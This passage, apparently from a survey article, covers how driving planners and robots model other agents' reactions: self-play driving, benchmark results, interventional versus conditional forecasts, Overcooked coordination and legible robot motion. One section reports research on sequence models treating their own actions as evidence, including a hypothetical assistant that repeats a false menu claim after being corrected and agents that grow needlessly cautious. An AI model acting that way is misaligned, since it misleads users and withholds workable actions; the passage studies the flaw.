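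The network learns about reactions from the consequences of its moves. If a car edges over and the copy behind it slows down, the car gets to its destination sooner, and training makes that move more likely in similar situations. If the copy doesn't slow down and they collide, training makes the move less likely. What the network has learned about reactions shows only in how it drives, not in an explicit estimate such as a 95% chance that the other driver will yield. For example, it turns left across oncoming traffic if the approaching car yields and waits if it doesn't.

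This takes a lot of practice. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes just under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. In one test, cars had to merge at a blockage that forced several lanes into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they drove forward without colliding, but only the cars on the right got past the blockage. After ten billion, cars in the leftmost lane sometimes got past too, and after 100 billion, or about 90 million km, every car got through reliably.

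Gigaflow beat the best specialised planners on three benchmarks without training on any of them. In long simulations with cautious settings, its cars averaged 3 million km between incidents, compared with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. The comparison favours Gigaflow, because the same network drives every simulated car with the same cautious settings. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown that such a driver works on real roads.

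A network trained only with copies of itself may learn how those copies react but little about how other road users do. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Applied Intuition that adds scripted road users to the copies. Some scripted cars keep their distance from the car in front, in a default, assertive or cautious style that can change during a run, and others use a rule-based planner. The system also includes crashed cars, construction zones and pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. TerraZero takes its road layouts from real maps but, like Gigaflow, learns without recordings of human driving.

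A smaller attempt to reproduce Gigaflow shows what can go wrong when a car learns to drive among copies of itself. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two networks about a tenth of Gigaflow's size on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They examined 56 failures in a benchmark where simple rules controlled the other cars. In 11% of them, the self-play car moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it from the side or behind. In a different benchmark, the car sometimes tried to pass a vehicle when another was approaching in the opposite direction. The car and the approaching vehicle both braked in time, but then neither did anything to clear the road.

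Sisask and colleagues also set up 63 encounters between two copies, one on a main road and the other on a side road with a give-way line. None collided. A human on the main road would expect the other car to stop, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the line from the cars changed who yielded in only one encounter, so the copies evidently had a way of settling who goes first that hardly depended on the line.

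One remedy is to combine self-play with human driving data. According to *SPACeR* (2025), self-play drivers may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. Its method uses a model trained on recorded traffic to reward the network for humanlike driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) adds a small amount of human data to self-play.

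Practising among other learners seems to help in itself. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares several ways of training a model called DrivoR. On one benchmark, self-play scored 14.6 points higher than copying recorded drivers and 3.1 points higher than a similar method with only one learning car. Part of the 3.1-point gain may come from more data rather than richer interactions, because self-play collects training data from every car in the simulation.

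### How much does modelling reactions help?

Many researchers compare planners on nuPlan, a simulator that builds scenes from recorded traffic and scores driving from 0 to 100 on safety, progress, comfort and obeying the rules. The tests here are closed-loop, meaning the planner's moves change what happens next. The other cars follow a simple rule for keeping their distance, so they react to the self-driving car only in limited ways.

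The cleanest evidence comes from *INTERACT*, which removed or replaced one part of the planner at a time. The table shows how each change affected the planner's score on a general set of difficult scenes (about 85 for the full system) and on 30 lane changes (89 for the full system).

| Change to the planner | Difficult scenes | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts ignore the ego vehicle's plan | +0.14 | −4.36 |
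| Forecasts assume constant velocity | −1.24 | −3.79 |
| No adjustment of the candidate manoeuvres | −2.92 | −4.95 |
| No candidate manoeuvres | −13.35 | −12.19 |

Forecasting reactions made no real difference on the difficult scenes, but it helped with lane changes, mainly because the car got further along its route. Whichever forecasts it used, the planner had no at-fault collisions in the 30 lane changes and always passed the benchmark's basic check for making progress. Ignoring its own influence therefore slowed the planner but didn't make it freeze. Assuming that everyone keeps their current velocity worked about as well as the learned forecasts that ignored the car's plan. The two differed by 0.57 points, which means little with only 30 scenes.

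Comparing whole planners can greatly overstate the value of reaction modelling. PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner that assumes constant velocity, scored 61.55 on the same lane changes, 27.5 points behind the full INTERACT system. But INTERACT lost only 3.79 points when it used constant-velocity forecasts too, so most of the gap must come from something else. A likely cause is that PDM-Closed considers only plans that follow its current lane, a serious handicap in a lane-change test. INTERACT's ten-point lead on the difficult scenes is also hard to interpret, because that set was built from scenes on which PDM-Closed had done badly.

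Constant-velocity forecasts can improve a planner that models reactions. The planner from *Driving is a Game*, which lets the cars adjust to one another over several rounds, scored 81.17 on lane changes. A version that first used constant-velocity forecasts to filter its candidate plans scored 84.53. The filter probably removes plans that are safe only if another driver gives way.

In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) tested whether perfect forecasts would improve driving. They took well-known planners that combine prediction with planning and replaced their forecasts with what the other road users would actually do, including how simulated cars would respond to the plan. They also ran the planners with no forecasts. Perfect forecasts didn't improve the driving. In one scene, a planner avoided a pedestrian at an intersection when it used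 its own inaccurate forecasts, but hit the pedestrian when given perfect ones.

Knowing the future may still be useful, since Distelzweig's team concludes that the planners were failing to use the information. This may be partly because a planner that learned its scoring alongside its own flawed forecasts can misjudge better ones. The planners also had poor options to choose from. In a scene where the car had to cross several lanes to reach its goal, four learned planners each produced 15 candidate paths, none of which changed lanes. A better forecast can't help a planner move into a gap in traffic if none of its candidate paths goes there. Poddar and colleagues' crowd robot, which gained nothing from a better predictor, may have had a similar problem.

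Distelzweig and colleagues therefore extended PDM-Closed with paths into every lane along the route. The table compares its results with those of the other planners, using figures from Wu and colleagues and *INTERACT*. The everyday scenes are the 1,118 in val14, a standard set. InterPlan's designers altered its 335 scenes to include rarer problems such as roadworks, jaywalkers and lane changes in dense traffic. Researchers often use only 80 of these scenes.

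| Planner | How it handles other drivers | Everyday scenes | InterPlan, 80 scenes | InterPlan, all 335 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Constant velocity | 92.1 | 42 | – |
| Extended PDM-Closed, 15 candidates | Builds on PDM-Closed | 92.3 | 42.0 | – |
| Extended PDM-Closed, 60 candidates | Builds on PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 63.7 | – |
| INTERACT | Forecasts reactions to each manoeuvre | 93.2 | 58.3 | 79.1 |
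| Gigaflow | Self-play | 93.8 | – | – |
| TerraZero | Self-play with scripted road users | 94.2 | 70.9 | 71.3 |

The planners' scores differ little on the everyday scenes, perhaps because most of those scenes require little more than following a lane. On the 80 harder scenes, increasing the number of candidates from 15 to 60 raised the extended planner's score by almost 22 points. That put it ahead of INTERACT, which forecasts reactions but keeps only five manoeuvres. TerraZero did better than both on those 80 scenes, but INTERACT beat it by almost eight points on the full set, so the results don't show clearly whether explicit forecasts or self-play works better. TerraZero's weakest component on the full set was progress along the route, at 67.1, while its scores for avoiding collisions stayed above 90.

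Reaction modelling looks more valuable in tests that focus on other drivers' willingness to yield. Mustafa and colleagues tested their probing planner in three such situations, with simulated drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. They compared it with a predict-then-plan version and with simpler versions that also forecast reactions. The probing planner completed 75% of its merges into an adjacent lane, while the predict-then-plan version completed 37.5%. There were only about 20 runs per situation, but a difference that large is probably real.

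The simpler versions did worse. They completed between 56% and 63% of the adjacent-lane merges, but on the on-ramp they collided in 15% to 25% of runs, compared with 10% for predict-then-plan and none for the probing planner. They collided because they wrongly predicted that the approaching car would yield. In left turns across oncoming traffic, one of them deadlocked in 30% of runs, twice as often as the planner that ignored reactions.

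## When does a model of others' reactions mislead the machine?

Some of Mustafa and colleagues' planners did worse than one that ignored reactions, because they overestimated how likely others were to yield. Learning reactions from recorded traffic can cause this error. In recordings, a driver who speeds through a gap usually does so after seeing the other driver start to yield. A model trained on these recordings correctly learns that speeding through and yielding occur together. But a planner that uses this model to compare its options will wrongly predict that speeding through makes others yield.

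Suppose 30% of drivers on a main road decide to let someone in. A merging driver goes ahead 90% of the time when the other car is yielding, and 5% of the time when it isn't. Among the recorded merges in which the driver went ahead, the other driver yielded in 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 89%. But if a self-driving car goes ahead regardless, the only drivers who let it in will be the 30% who had already decided to yield and any others who brake in time once they see it coming. In the merge game, moving over earned 3 if the driver yielded and −8 otherwise. The expected payoff looks like about 1.7 if 89% of drivers yield, but it is −4.7 if only 30% do.

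### Seeing and doing

*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) defines conditional prediction more strictly than many roboticists do, as a forecast of what other agents do when we observe the car following a plan. A planner needs an interventional prediction, which forecasts what other agents do when something makes the car follow the plan and they find out only as it happens.

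They showed the difference in a simulation of two cars heading for a point where their paths cross. Both start 15 m from that point, with the human driving at 8 m/s and the robot car at 5 m/s. The car that would arrive sooner at its current speed has right of way, and the other aims to stop at the crossing point. The human would arrive after 1.9 seconds and the robot car after 3, so the human has right of way. The robot car nevertheless accelerates at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s.

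A quick calculation shows that the timing is tight. The robot car reaches the crossing point after 1.75 seconds, and a human who holds 8 m/s gets there an eighth of a second later. The robot car gains right of way after 0.75 seconds. By then the human is 9 m from the crossing point and would have to brake at about 3.6 m/s² to stop in time, more than twice the comfortable rate in the driver model.

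In the conditional forecast, the human always yields and the cars never collide. When Tang and colleagues simulated the same manoeuvre 10,000 times, some of the humans didn't yield, and those who did started braking much later than the forecast implied.

This happens because the simulated drivers' speeds vary at random, and a driver in this model normally speeds through only with right of way. If we observe the robot car speeding through, the human has probably happened to slow down early. The conditional forecast is based on the runs in which that happened, but a robot car that follows a fixed plan also speeds through when the human hasn't slowed down.

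The two forecasts are

conditional: p(x_h,1:T | x_h,0, x_r,0, x_r,1:T)

interventional: p(x_h,1:T | x_h,0, x_r,0, do(x_r,1:T))

where x_h and x_r are the positions and speeds of the human's car and the robot car, 0 is the present and 1:T are the future time steps. The do(…) comes from the mathematics of causality and means that something outside the system sets the robot car's path. Splitting both expressions into time steps shows where they differ:

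conditional ∝ ∏ₜ p(human's step t | past) × p(robot car's step t | past)

interventional = ∏ₜ p(human's step t | past)

The extra factor is the probability that an ordinary driver in the robot car's place would have made that move, given what the human had done so far. An ordinary driver speeds through when the human slows early, so the factor gives more weight to futures in which the human does that. The conditional forecast in effect describes a human who knows the robot car's plan in advance.

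### A test for leaked information

Researchers can't rerun recorded traffic to see what a driver would have done if another car had acted differently, so Tang and colleagues devised a test based on timing. A driver's movements over the next two seconds can't depend on what another car does in the fifth second. If a model forecasts those two seconds better when given the other car's path for the fifth second, information from the future is leaking into the forecast.

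Researchers tested Trajectron++, a forecasting network, on the public driving dataset nuScenes. They cut six seconds of the ego vehicle's future path into three pieces and measured how much each piece improved the forecast of other road users over the first two seconds. They divided the credit using the Shapley value, a game-theory method that averages the improvement from adding a piece over every combination of the other pieces. The table shows how much each piece reduced the error in the final forecast position, on average.

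| Piece of the ego vehicle's path | Original network | Leak blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | 3.3 cm | 1.6 cm |
| 2–4 s | 1.2 cm | 0.0 cm |
| 4–6 s | 1.1 cm | 0.0 cm |

About 40% of the original network's improvement came from parts of the path that the other drivers could not have seen yet. This information leaked through a component that summarised the whole path and fed the summary into the forecast from the start. When the team blocked the leak, the later parts of the path no longer contributed to the improvement.

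Ordinary scoring would have favoured the leaky network. The score measured the probability each network assigned to the recorded movements. Receiving the ego vehicle's path improved the leaky network's score by 13.4%, compared with 4.8% for the version without the leak. Recorded data creates this bias because the recorded drivers were all responding to one another. Their movements therefore follow the conditional distribution, and the model that fits it best gets the best score.

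These errors of about a centimetre are averages over ordinary traffic, where most cars hardly affect one another. Tang and colleagues expect the bias to appear mainly in highly interactive scenes, which are rare. They didn't test whether the leak would make a real car drive worse.

### What step-by-step forecasts fix

Forecasts generated one step at a time, like SMART's, don't have this leak. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar system from Waymo. At the third step, the driver behind can respond to the ego vehicle's first two moves but not to its fourth. The plan fixes the ego vehicle's moves, so the calculation leaves out their probability, as an interventional forecast should.

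For comparison, the team also built a "leaky" version that revealed the whole path in advance. On a standard accuracy measure, step-by-step forecasts scored 3.7% higher than forecasts that ignored the path, and leaky forecasts scored 8.2% higher. Seff and colleagues attributed the larger gain mainly to forecasts that would make no sense as reactions. For example, suppose a self-driving car is waiting behind another car. In recordings, the rear car moves off because the front car has. A leaky model therefore forecasts that the front car will move if the self-driving car does, which makes driving into the front car look safe.

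They warn that Tolstaya and colleagues' network may make this mistake. SMART should avoid it, although *INTERACT* still has to limit how much its final plan differs from the manoeuvre in the forecast.

A model that gets the order of events right can still be misled by a hidden common cause. Suppose a driver waves a merging car in and then slows down. The recording contains only the cars' positions, so it shows the merging car edging over and the car behind slowing half a second later. A step-by-step model will learn that edging over makes drivers slow down, when the wave caused both. A self-driving car that edges over without an invitation will then get less cooperation than it expects. More recordings of the same kind won't help, because the wave isn't in them either. Seff and colleagues accept this limit and don't claim that their system learns causes.

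A planner is safer if it doesn't rely fully on its forecast. In *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (Isele, 2019), the car attempts a merge only if it can still slow down and return to its lane when the other driver refuses to yield. The planner rules out every move that would cause a collision under any predicted response, however unlikely, so a wrong probability is much less dangerous. But Isele points out that the car may still be in danger if the other driver does something the planner hasn't predicted at all.

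### Models that treat their own actions as evidence

Language models can make a similar mistake. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) studies sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence and can act by carrying out their predictions. In its simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model then has to choose without knowing, so it picks at random. Because the expert's choice always matched the prize's location in the training data, once the model has picked box 1, it predicts with certainty that the prize is there, although the chance is still 50%.

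The correction is the same as in the two-car example. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o what the model then observes, the two ways of updating are

action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The first includes P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have chosen a. That factor is appropriate when an expert chose a, but not when the model chose it without knowing θ.

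Ortega and colleagues also tried five slot machines. One pays out 75% of the time, and the others each pay out 25% of the time. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model first chooses machine 3 and wins nothing. If the choice counts as evidence, it multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best by 6, and the loss multiplies them by 1/3, so the probability rises from 20% to 33%. If only the loss counts, the probability falls to about 8%.

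The first kind of update can therefore keep a model playing a losing machine. In one run, the model chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although it paid out only five times. Two of the three runs that used this update settled on a wrong machine. In all three runs where the update treated the model's actions as interventions, the model was mostly playing the best machine by the end.

A language model's actions are the words it writes. Ortega's team imagined a fast-food assistant that claims cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer corrects it and it agrees, but when the customer asks again, it repeats the original claim. The assistant predicts its next sentence from text that includes its own earlier claim, and it treats that claim as if someone who knew the menu had written it. The resulting error is small if the rest of the conversation makes the hidden facts clear, but can otherwise be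 large.

They also propose a way to train the error out. The model acts, an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what they would have done at that point, and the model learns from the expert's choice. The expert must be available during training. Recorded demonstrations aren't enough, because they don't show what would have followed if the model had acted differently.

The mistake can also make an agent too cautious. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes how this happens when a few experts in the training data use an action well and many others use it badly. If most recorded drivers who try a tight merge lose their nerve halfway, a model will correctly predict that tight merges end badly. An agent guided by that prediction will avoid tight merges even if it could complete them safely.

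Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, extend these results to language-model agents that use software tools. They consider an agent that runs an online shop and has often seen a payment update followed by a shipment. If a fraud check that the agent can't see triggers both, changing the payment record won't send the parcel. They prove that, with a hidden cause like this, even a perfect model of the recorded events can mispredict the effects of the agent's actions. In the simplest case they analyse, the squared error is at least (γ × shift)², where γ is how strongly the hidden cause affects the outcome, and the shift is how much the hidden cause's expected value differs between observing the action and taking it. The error can also spread to later steps, where it may grow, shrink or cancel out.

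Song and Cai have the agent record what follows its own actions and look for responses that recur with the same direction and delay. This improved planning in their tests, most clearly with tools where one step determines which steps are valid next. They guarantee only that the method finds the real links between actions and responses. The basic rule keeps a link after one successful check, so it could also keep a coincidence that passes the check.

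An agent's own actions aren't always clean experiments, either. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), they count as interventions only if the agent chooses them independently of whatever else affects the thing it is changing. Writing to a database can meet this condition, but rephrasing a prompt to the same language model doesn't, because the model is part of both the action and the response. An agent that negotiates with a copy of itself may have a similar problem, but Song and Cai's tests don't involve live counterparts, so they can't measure how much this matters in a negotiation.

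### Expecting an ideal partner

Ortega and colleagues note that reinforcement learning treats an agent's own actions as choices, so it avoids the error of treating them as evidence. But an agent trained by self-play learns to expect partners who behave exactly as it does.

Expecting the other agent to make its best move does little harm in a competitive game, where an opponent's mistake can only help. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an agent plans for a reward of 3 and gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative version, the agent aims for 8, which it can get only if its partner also makes the best move. The partner makes a different move, and the agent gets 1, the worst possible result.

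Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each onion soup they serve. The team trained one agent by self-play, another with a small population of other agents, and a third with a model of human players. The human model was crude because it learned to imitate people from only about eight recorded games per kitchen.

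The first two agents did very well when paired with agents of their own type and much worse with a simulated human. The team then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played in five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, it did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = 0.01).

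That result is weaker than it looks because the main analysis left out 41 games. In many of them, people mostly watched the agent or got in its way instead of trying to cook, perhaps to see what would break it. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The advantage was also smaller with real people than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the self-play agent's habits.

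In one kitchen, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top pot. People used both, so it would stand waiting for someone to deliver a soup while that person was filling the other pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it expected everyone to go round in one direction and kept bumping into people until they gave way. Sisask and colleagues' self-play cars, which mostly ignored a give-way line, had also developed a convention that other drivers wouldn't know.

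A slightly wrong model of human behaviour can still mislead a planner. Carroll's team also built an agent that planned its moves around the human model, and tested it with a second model trained on different recordings of people. The agent and the second model often got stuck in a loop and served little or no soup. Neither chose its moves with any randomness in that test, so nothing broke the loop.

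### Training with more varied partners

One remedy is to train the agent with many different partners, including some that are only half trained, so it can't rely on a single convention. The partners also need different goals. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a version of the game in which tomato soup takes more work than onion soup. Partners trained for the highest score all make onion soup, so an agent trained with them interferes with a person who wants to make tomato soup.

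Another approach deliberately trains partners that follow different conventions. In a user study set in the ring-shaped kitchen, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that people scored higher with an agent trained this way than with an expert human partner.

Carroll and colleagues suspected that a self-play agent might also learn more general habits if it had to work in many kitchens. Later research found that this helps with human partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens. They also trained the agent to predict what would happen next, which required it to anticipate its partner. In a test, 73 people played in two kitchens that were new to the agent. It outscored five other methods, even though four of them had trained in those kitchens, and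 people found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

The agent also appears to estimate its partner's skill. In one situation, it puts its onion in the nearest pot if its partner plays well, but goes to another pot to complete at least one soup if the partner plays badly. Zhang and colleagues found that its estimates of people's skill loosely matched their self-reported experience.

Driving researchers have a simpler option, because they have plenty of recordings of people driving. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. They then trained cars by self-play with a penalty for departing from it:

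loss = (1 − λ) × self-play loss + λ × D(τ ‖ π)

τ is the imitation network's probability for each possible action, and π is the self-play car's. D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large here when the car rarely does what a person probably would. With λ at only 0.06, the cars' paths were about 60% closer to the human ones, and the cars reached their goals only slightly less often. The table shows how often cars collided in the 200 training scenes.

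| Training method | Collisions with copies | Collisions with recorded humans |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 14.0% | 12.0% |
| Self-play only | 4.0% | 24.2% |
| Self-play with the human penalty | 3.0% | 10.1% |

The self-play cars collided six times as often with recorded human drivers as with copies of themselves. The penalty cut those collisions by more than half. In 10,000 new scenes, it reduced the collision rate with recorded drivers from 27.3% to 14.7%. These rates are high partly because a recorded car follows its original path whatever happens, even into a car that a real driver would have braked for.

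Cornelisse and colleagues later tested the idea again with more than 60 years of simulated driving, counting only the collisions that the self-driving car caused. A car trained by self-play alone caused collisions in 2.1% of scenes. Adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced this to 0.7%, and adding three hours reduced it to 0.6%. A model that learned mainly by imitating 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes.

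The remaining collisions were also milder. About 23% of those under pure self-play involved a change in speed of more than 15 mph, compared with 2% under the best human-regularised version. The human data made the cars leave bigger gaps and take longer to reach their destinations. However, with the 30-minute version, the cars left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%. The regularised cars still caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of the 200 hardest interactive scenes.

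Even the improved cars have been tested mainly with recorded drivers, who can't react to them, and with simulated cars that follow simple rules. Real people would both react and learn. In one of Carroll's kitchens, the self-play agent always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when someone was standing in the way. People learned its route and moved aside before it reached them.

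## How can a machine's behaviour show what it is about to do?

Unlike the *Overcooked* players, someone who meets a machine for the first time hasn't learned its habits and has to work out what it will do from how it moves. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two ways movement can help. Predictable motion is what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, while legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it early.

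Moving as people expect can conflict with showing the goal early. Suppose two cups stand close together and a robot arm reaches straight for the one on the right. Anyone who knows which cup the robot is fetching will expect this path. Anyone else will have to wait until the hand is nearly there, because a reach for the left cup would look much the same at first. If the hand swings out to the right, the goal becomes clear sooner, but the path is longer and less like what people expect.

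### What part of a path gives away

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that observers expect efficient movement. Each path has a cost C, such as its length, and the observer considers costlier paths exponentially less likely. When the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q, the probability that the observer gives to a goal G is

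P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) × P(G)

V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of any path from Q to G, and V_G(S) is the lowest cost from the start, S. P(G) is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The fraction compares going to G through Q with going there directly. A goal becomes less likely if Q would be a detour on the way to it. The formula includes only the lowest-cost way for the robot to finish its movement, although an exact calculation would include every way.

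Suppose the robot starts at (0, 0), its goal is at (1, 4), and another possible goal is at (−1, 4). Cost is path length, and the observer initially considers both goals equally likely. Because the goals are equally far from the start, most of the formula cancels, leaving only the distances from Q. At (0.25, 1), on the straight path, the robot is 3.09 from its goal and 3.25 from the other one, so the observer gives the right goal a probability of only 1 / (1 + exp(3.09 − 3.25)) ≈ 0.54. If the robot swings out to (0.75, 1) instead, the distances are 3.01 and 3.47, and the probability rises to 0.61. The table shows how much this detour adds to the path length if the robot then goes straight to its goal.

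| Robot passes through | Probability of the right goal at that point | Total path length | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 1), the straight path | 0.54 | 4.12 | – |
| (0.75, 1) | 0.61 | 4.26 | 3% |
| (1.5, 1) | 0.70 | 4.84 | 17% |
| (3, 1) | 0.80 | 6.77 | 64% |

The first swerve is cheap because bending a path slightly hardly lengthens it. Larger ones quickly become expensive.

A score for the whole path has to reward early recognition, since almost any path is clear by the end. Dragan and Srinivasa use

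legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

where G* is the true goal and f(t) is a weight that shrinks over time, such as T − t for a movement that lasts T seconds. For a rough version, we can check the path at heights 1, 2 and 3 and weight the probabilities 3, 2 and 1. The straight path gives 0.54, 0.61 and 0.73, for a score of 0.59. The path through (0.75, 1) gives 0.61, 0.67 and 0.76, for a score of 0.66.

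A planner that maximised only this score would keep exaggerating, because the probability in the table keeps rising as the robot swings further out. Dragan and Srinivasa prove a similar result for the smoother cost they use, so they maximise legibility subject to C ≤ β, where β limits how inefficient the path may be. They argue that beyond some limit, real observers stop comparing the two goals and begin to wonder whether the robot is broken.

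### How people read the robot

In their first experiment, 432 people recruited online watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two nearby objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. Correct answers scored higher the earlier they came, and wrong answers scored zero. Legible motion averaged 6.75 and predictable motion 5.73, while random guessing would have scored about 2.5. Other participants drew the path they expected, then rated how well the video matched it on a seven-point scale. They rated predictable motion 0.8 points higher than legible motion. Both effects were statistically significant but small.

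The ratings also showed a problem with the model, because HERB's straight reach didn't match people's expectations any better than its exaggerated one. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, each gave a different answer. One thought its big hand would have to go round the other object to avoid knocking it over, and another thought it could move only one joint at a time. A robot can't easily meet or make use of expectations that differ this much from person to person.

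In a second experiment, with 297 usable responses, the researchers varied how far the dot could exaggerate its movement. Legibility improved up to a middle setting but no further. The researchers then showed another 90 people only the first half of the movement. These viewers identified the goal more often and more confidently at the middle setting than with no exaggeration or at the most extreme setting. At the most extreme setting, they were also more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither object.

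Working next to a robot is harder than watching one on video. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup while the person collected ingredients from bins of the same colour, so the person had to work out which cup the robot was reaching for. Everyone worked with three kinds of motion, which were legible, predictable and "functional". Functional motion only has to reach the cup without hitting anything.

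When the cups stood close together, people recognised the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 people were faster. When the cups were far apart, legible motion made no difference. Twelve people liked the legible version best. But the time to complete the order didn't fall significantly, partly because some people guessed the cup early and then looked back at the robot to check.

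Functional motion did much worse than both, but the comparison is lopsided because the researchers deliberately chose the most misleading of several functional paths. People look for intentions in a machine's movements whether or not its designers put any signals there. A random search had produced the path, yet one person said the robot had "tricked me" and another thought it had its own agenda.

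Legible motion may matter less to someone who is checking a robot's work. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each watched a robot arm put 64 coloured shapes into holes. Their job was to push the arm towards the right hole if it was about to make a mistake. Legible motion didn't significantly improve their judgement of when the arm would fail, although with only ten people in each condition, the study could have missed a modest effect. The robot's record mattered more. People left 11% of the mistakes uncorrected when the robot usually failed, compared with 3% when it usually succeeded. The worse robot also made three times as many mistakes, so people may have tired of correcting it.

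### Crowded tables and several observers

Exaggeration works best with two possible goals, because moving away from one means moving towards the other. Suppose we add a third object at (3, 4) to the earlier example. On the straight path, at (0.25, 1), the observer gives the right goal a probability of 0.36 and the new object 0.33. On the swerving path, at (0.75, 1), the right goal still gets 0.36 but the new object gets 0.41, so the swerve that helped before now makes the new object look more likely. Dragan and Srinivasa found that for the middle object in a row, the most legible path is the straight one.

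It is harder to tell what a robot is reaching for on a cluttered table, as real tables often are. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) had 40 people guess which object a real robot was reaching for, among either five evenly spaced objects or 20 jumbled ones. They tested an established legible planner, which is designed to make the robot's target clear from its movement, and a new one that steers away from every object except the target. With both planners, guesses were much further off in the clutter. The new planner did better than the established one in the clutter but not among the five evenly spaced objects, so a test with only those five wouldn't have shown which planner to use on a cluttered table.

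Observers in different places can also see the same movement differently. A swing to the right is obvious from behind the robot, but someone standing far to its right mostly sees the hand come a little closer. Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues describe an earlier planner that looks for the best path for the whole group. That path may be less clear to each person than one planned for that person alone. The planner's designers tested it with simulated videos of a tidy scene.

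### Lights, text and speech

A robot could also announce its next move. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared ways of signalling using videos of Spot, a robot dog. Spot might lean or crouch, flash lights, display a phrase or speak it. The researchers showed 210 people ten clips each and asked them to choose what the robot would do next, such as turn left or let a pedestrian go first.

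| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body movement | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Speech | about 82% |
| Text | about 88% |

With six possible answers, 14% is no better than guessing, so the clips revealed almost nothing without a signal. Text and speech had an advantage because they nearly stated the answer. The display read "turning left", and one of the choices was "turn left". The display was also enlarged for the videos, and the body movements hadn't been optimised for legibility. The gap would probably be smaller on a noisy street or among people who don't read English, but a lean or a crouch still seems unlikely to work as well as words.

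Body movement also made people slightly less confident than no signal did, even though it tripled their accuracy. Combining signals didn't make predictions more accurate than text or speech alone. When signals contradicted each other, such as text indicating a right turn while the body leaned left, people were less confident than when the signals agreed, but no less confident than with no signal. They also trusted the robot only slightly less. This is a little worrying, because a contradiction should make people wary.

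Researchers have proposed similar signals for self-driving cars, including lights and outside displays that tell pedestrians the car will yield. The robot dog study provides some indirect support for these signals, since in one scenario the robot announced at a crosswalk whether it or the pedestrian would go first. But the viewers were at home and risked nothing by guessing wrong. A pedestrian also has to know whom the message is for, and one car's signal that it will stop doesn't mean the car in the next lane will stop too.

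A display's main advantage is that it can work before the car has visibly slowed. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 40 m from a crossing. It can stop by braking steadily at 1.25 m/s², but after one second it is still doing 8.75 m/s, which is hard to tell from 10 m/s when seen from the front. A display could light up immediately. The car could also brake in a more legible way, at 2.5 m/s² for the first two seconds, which halves its speed while it is still 25 m away. (Sadigh and colleagues' simulated car, which backed up at an intersection to get a human to go first, had found a stronger version of this.)

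Braking is better evidence than a display because it is already part of stopping. A car that braked this way and then sped up again would lose about a second, but it would lose nothing by showing a false message. A message can also be false without anyone intending to deceive, because the display and the brakes may depend on different software, or the car may change its plan after announcing it.

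### When can you believe a cheap message?

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct downside for the sender and doesn't commit the sender to anything. Cheap talk can still be informative, depending on what the sender would gain by lying. The merge game from the first section includes a case where it is informative and one where it isn't.

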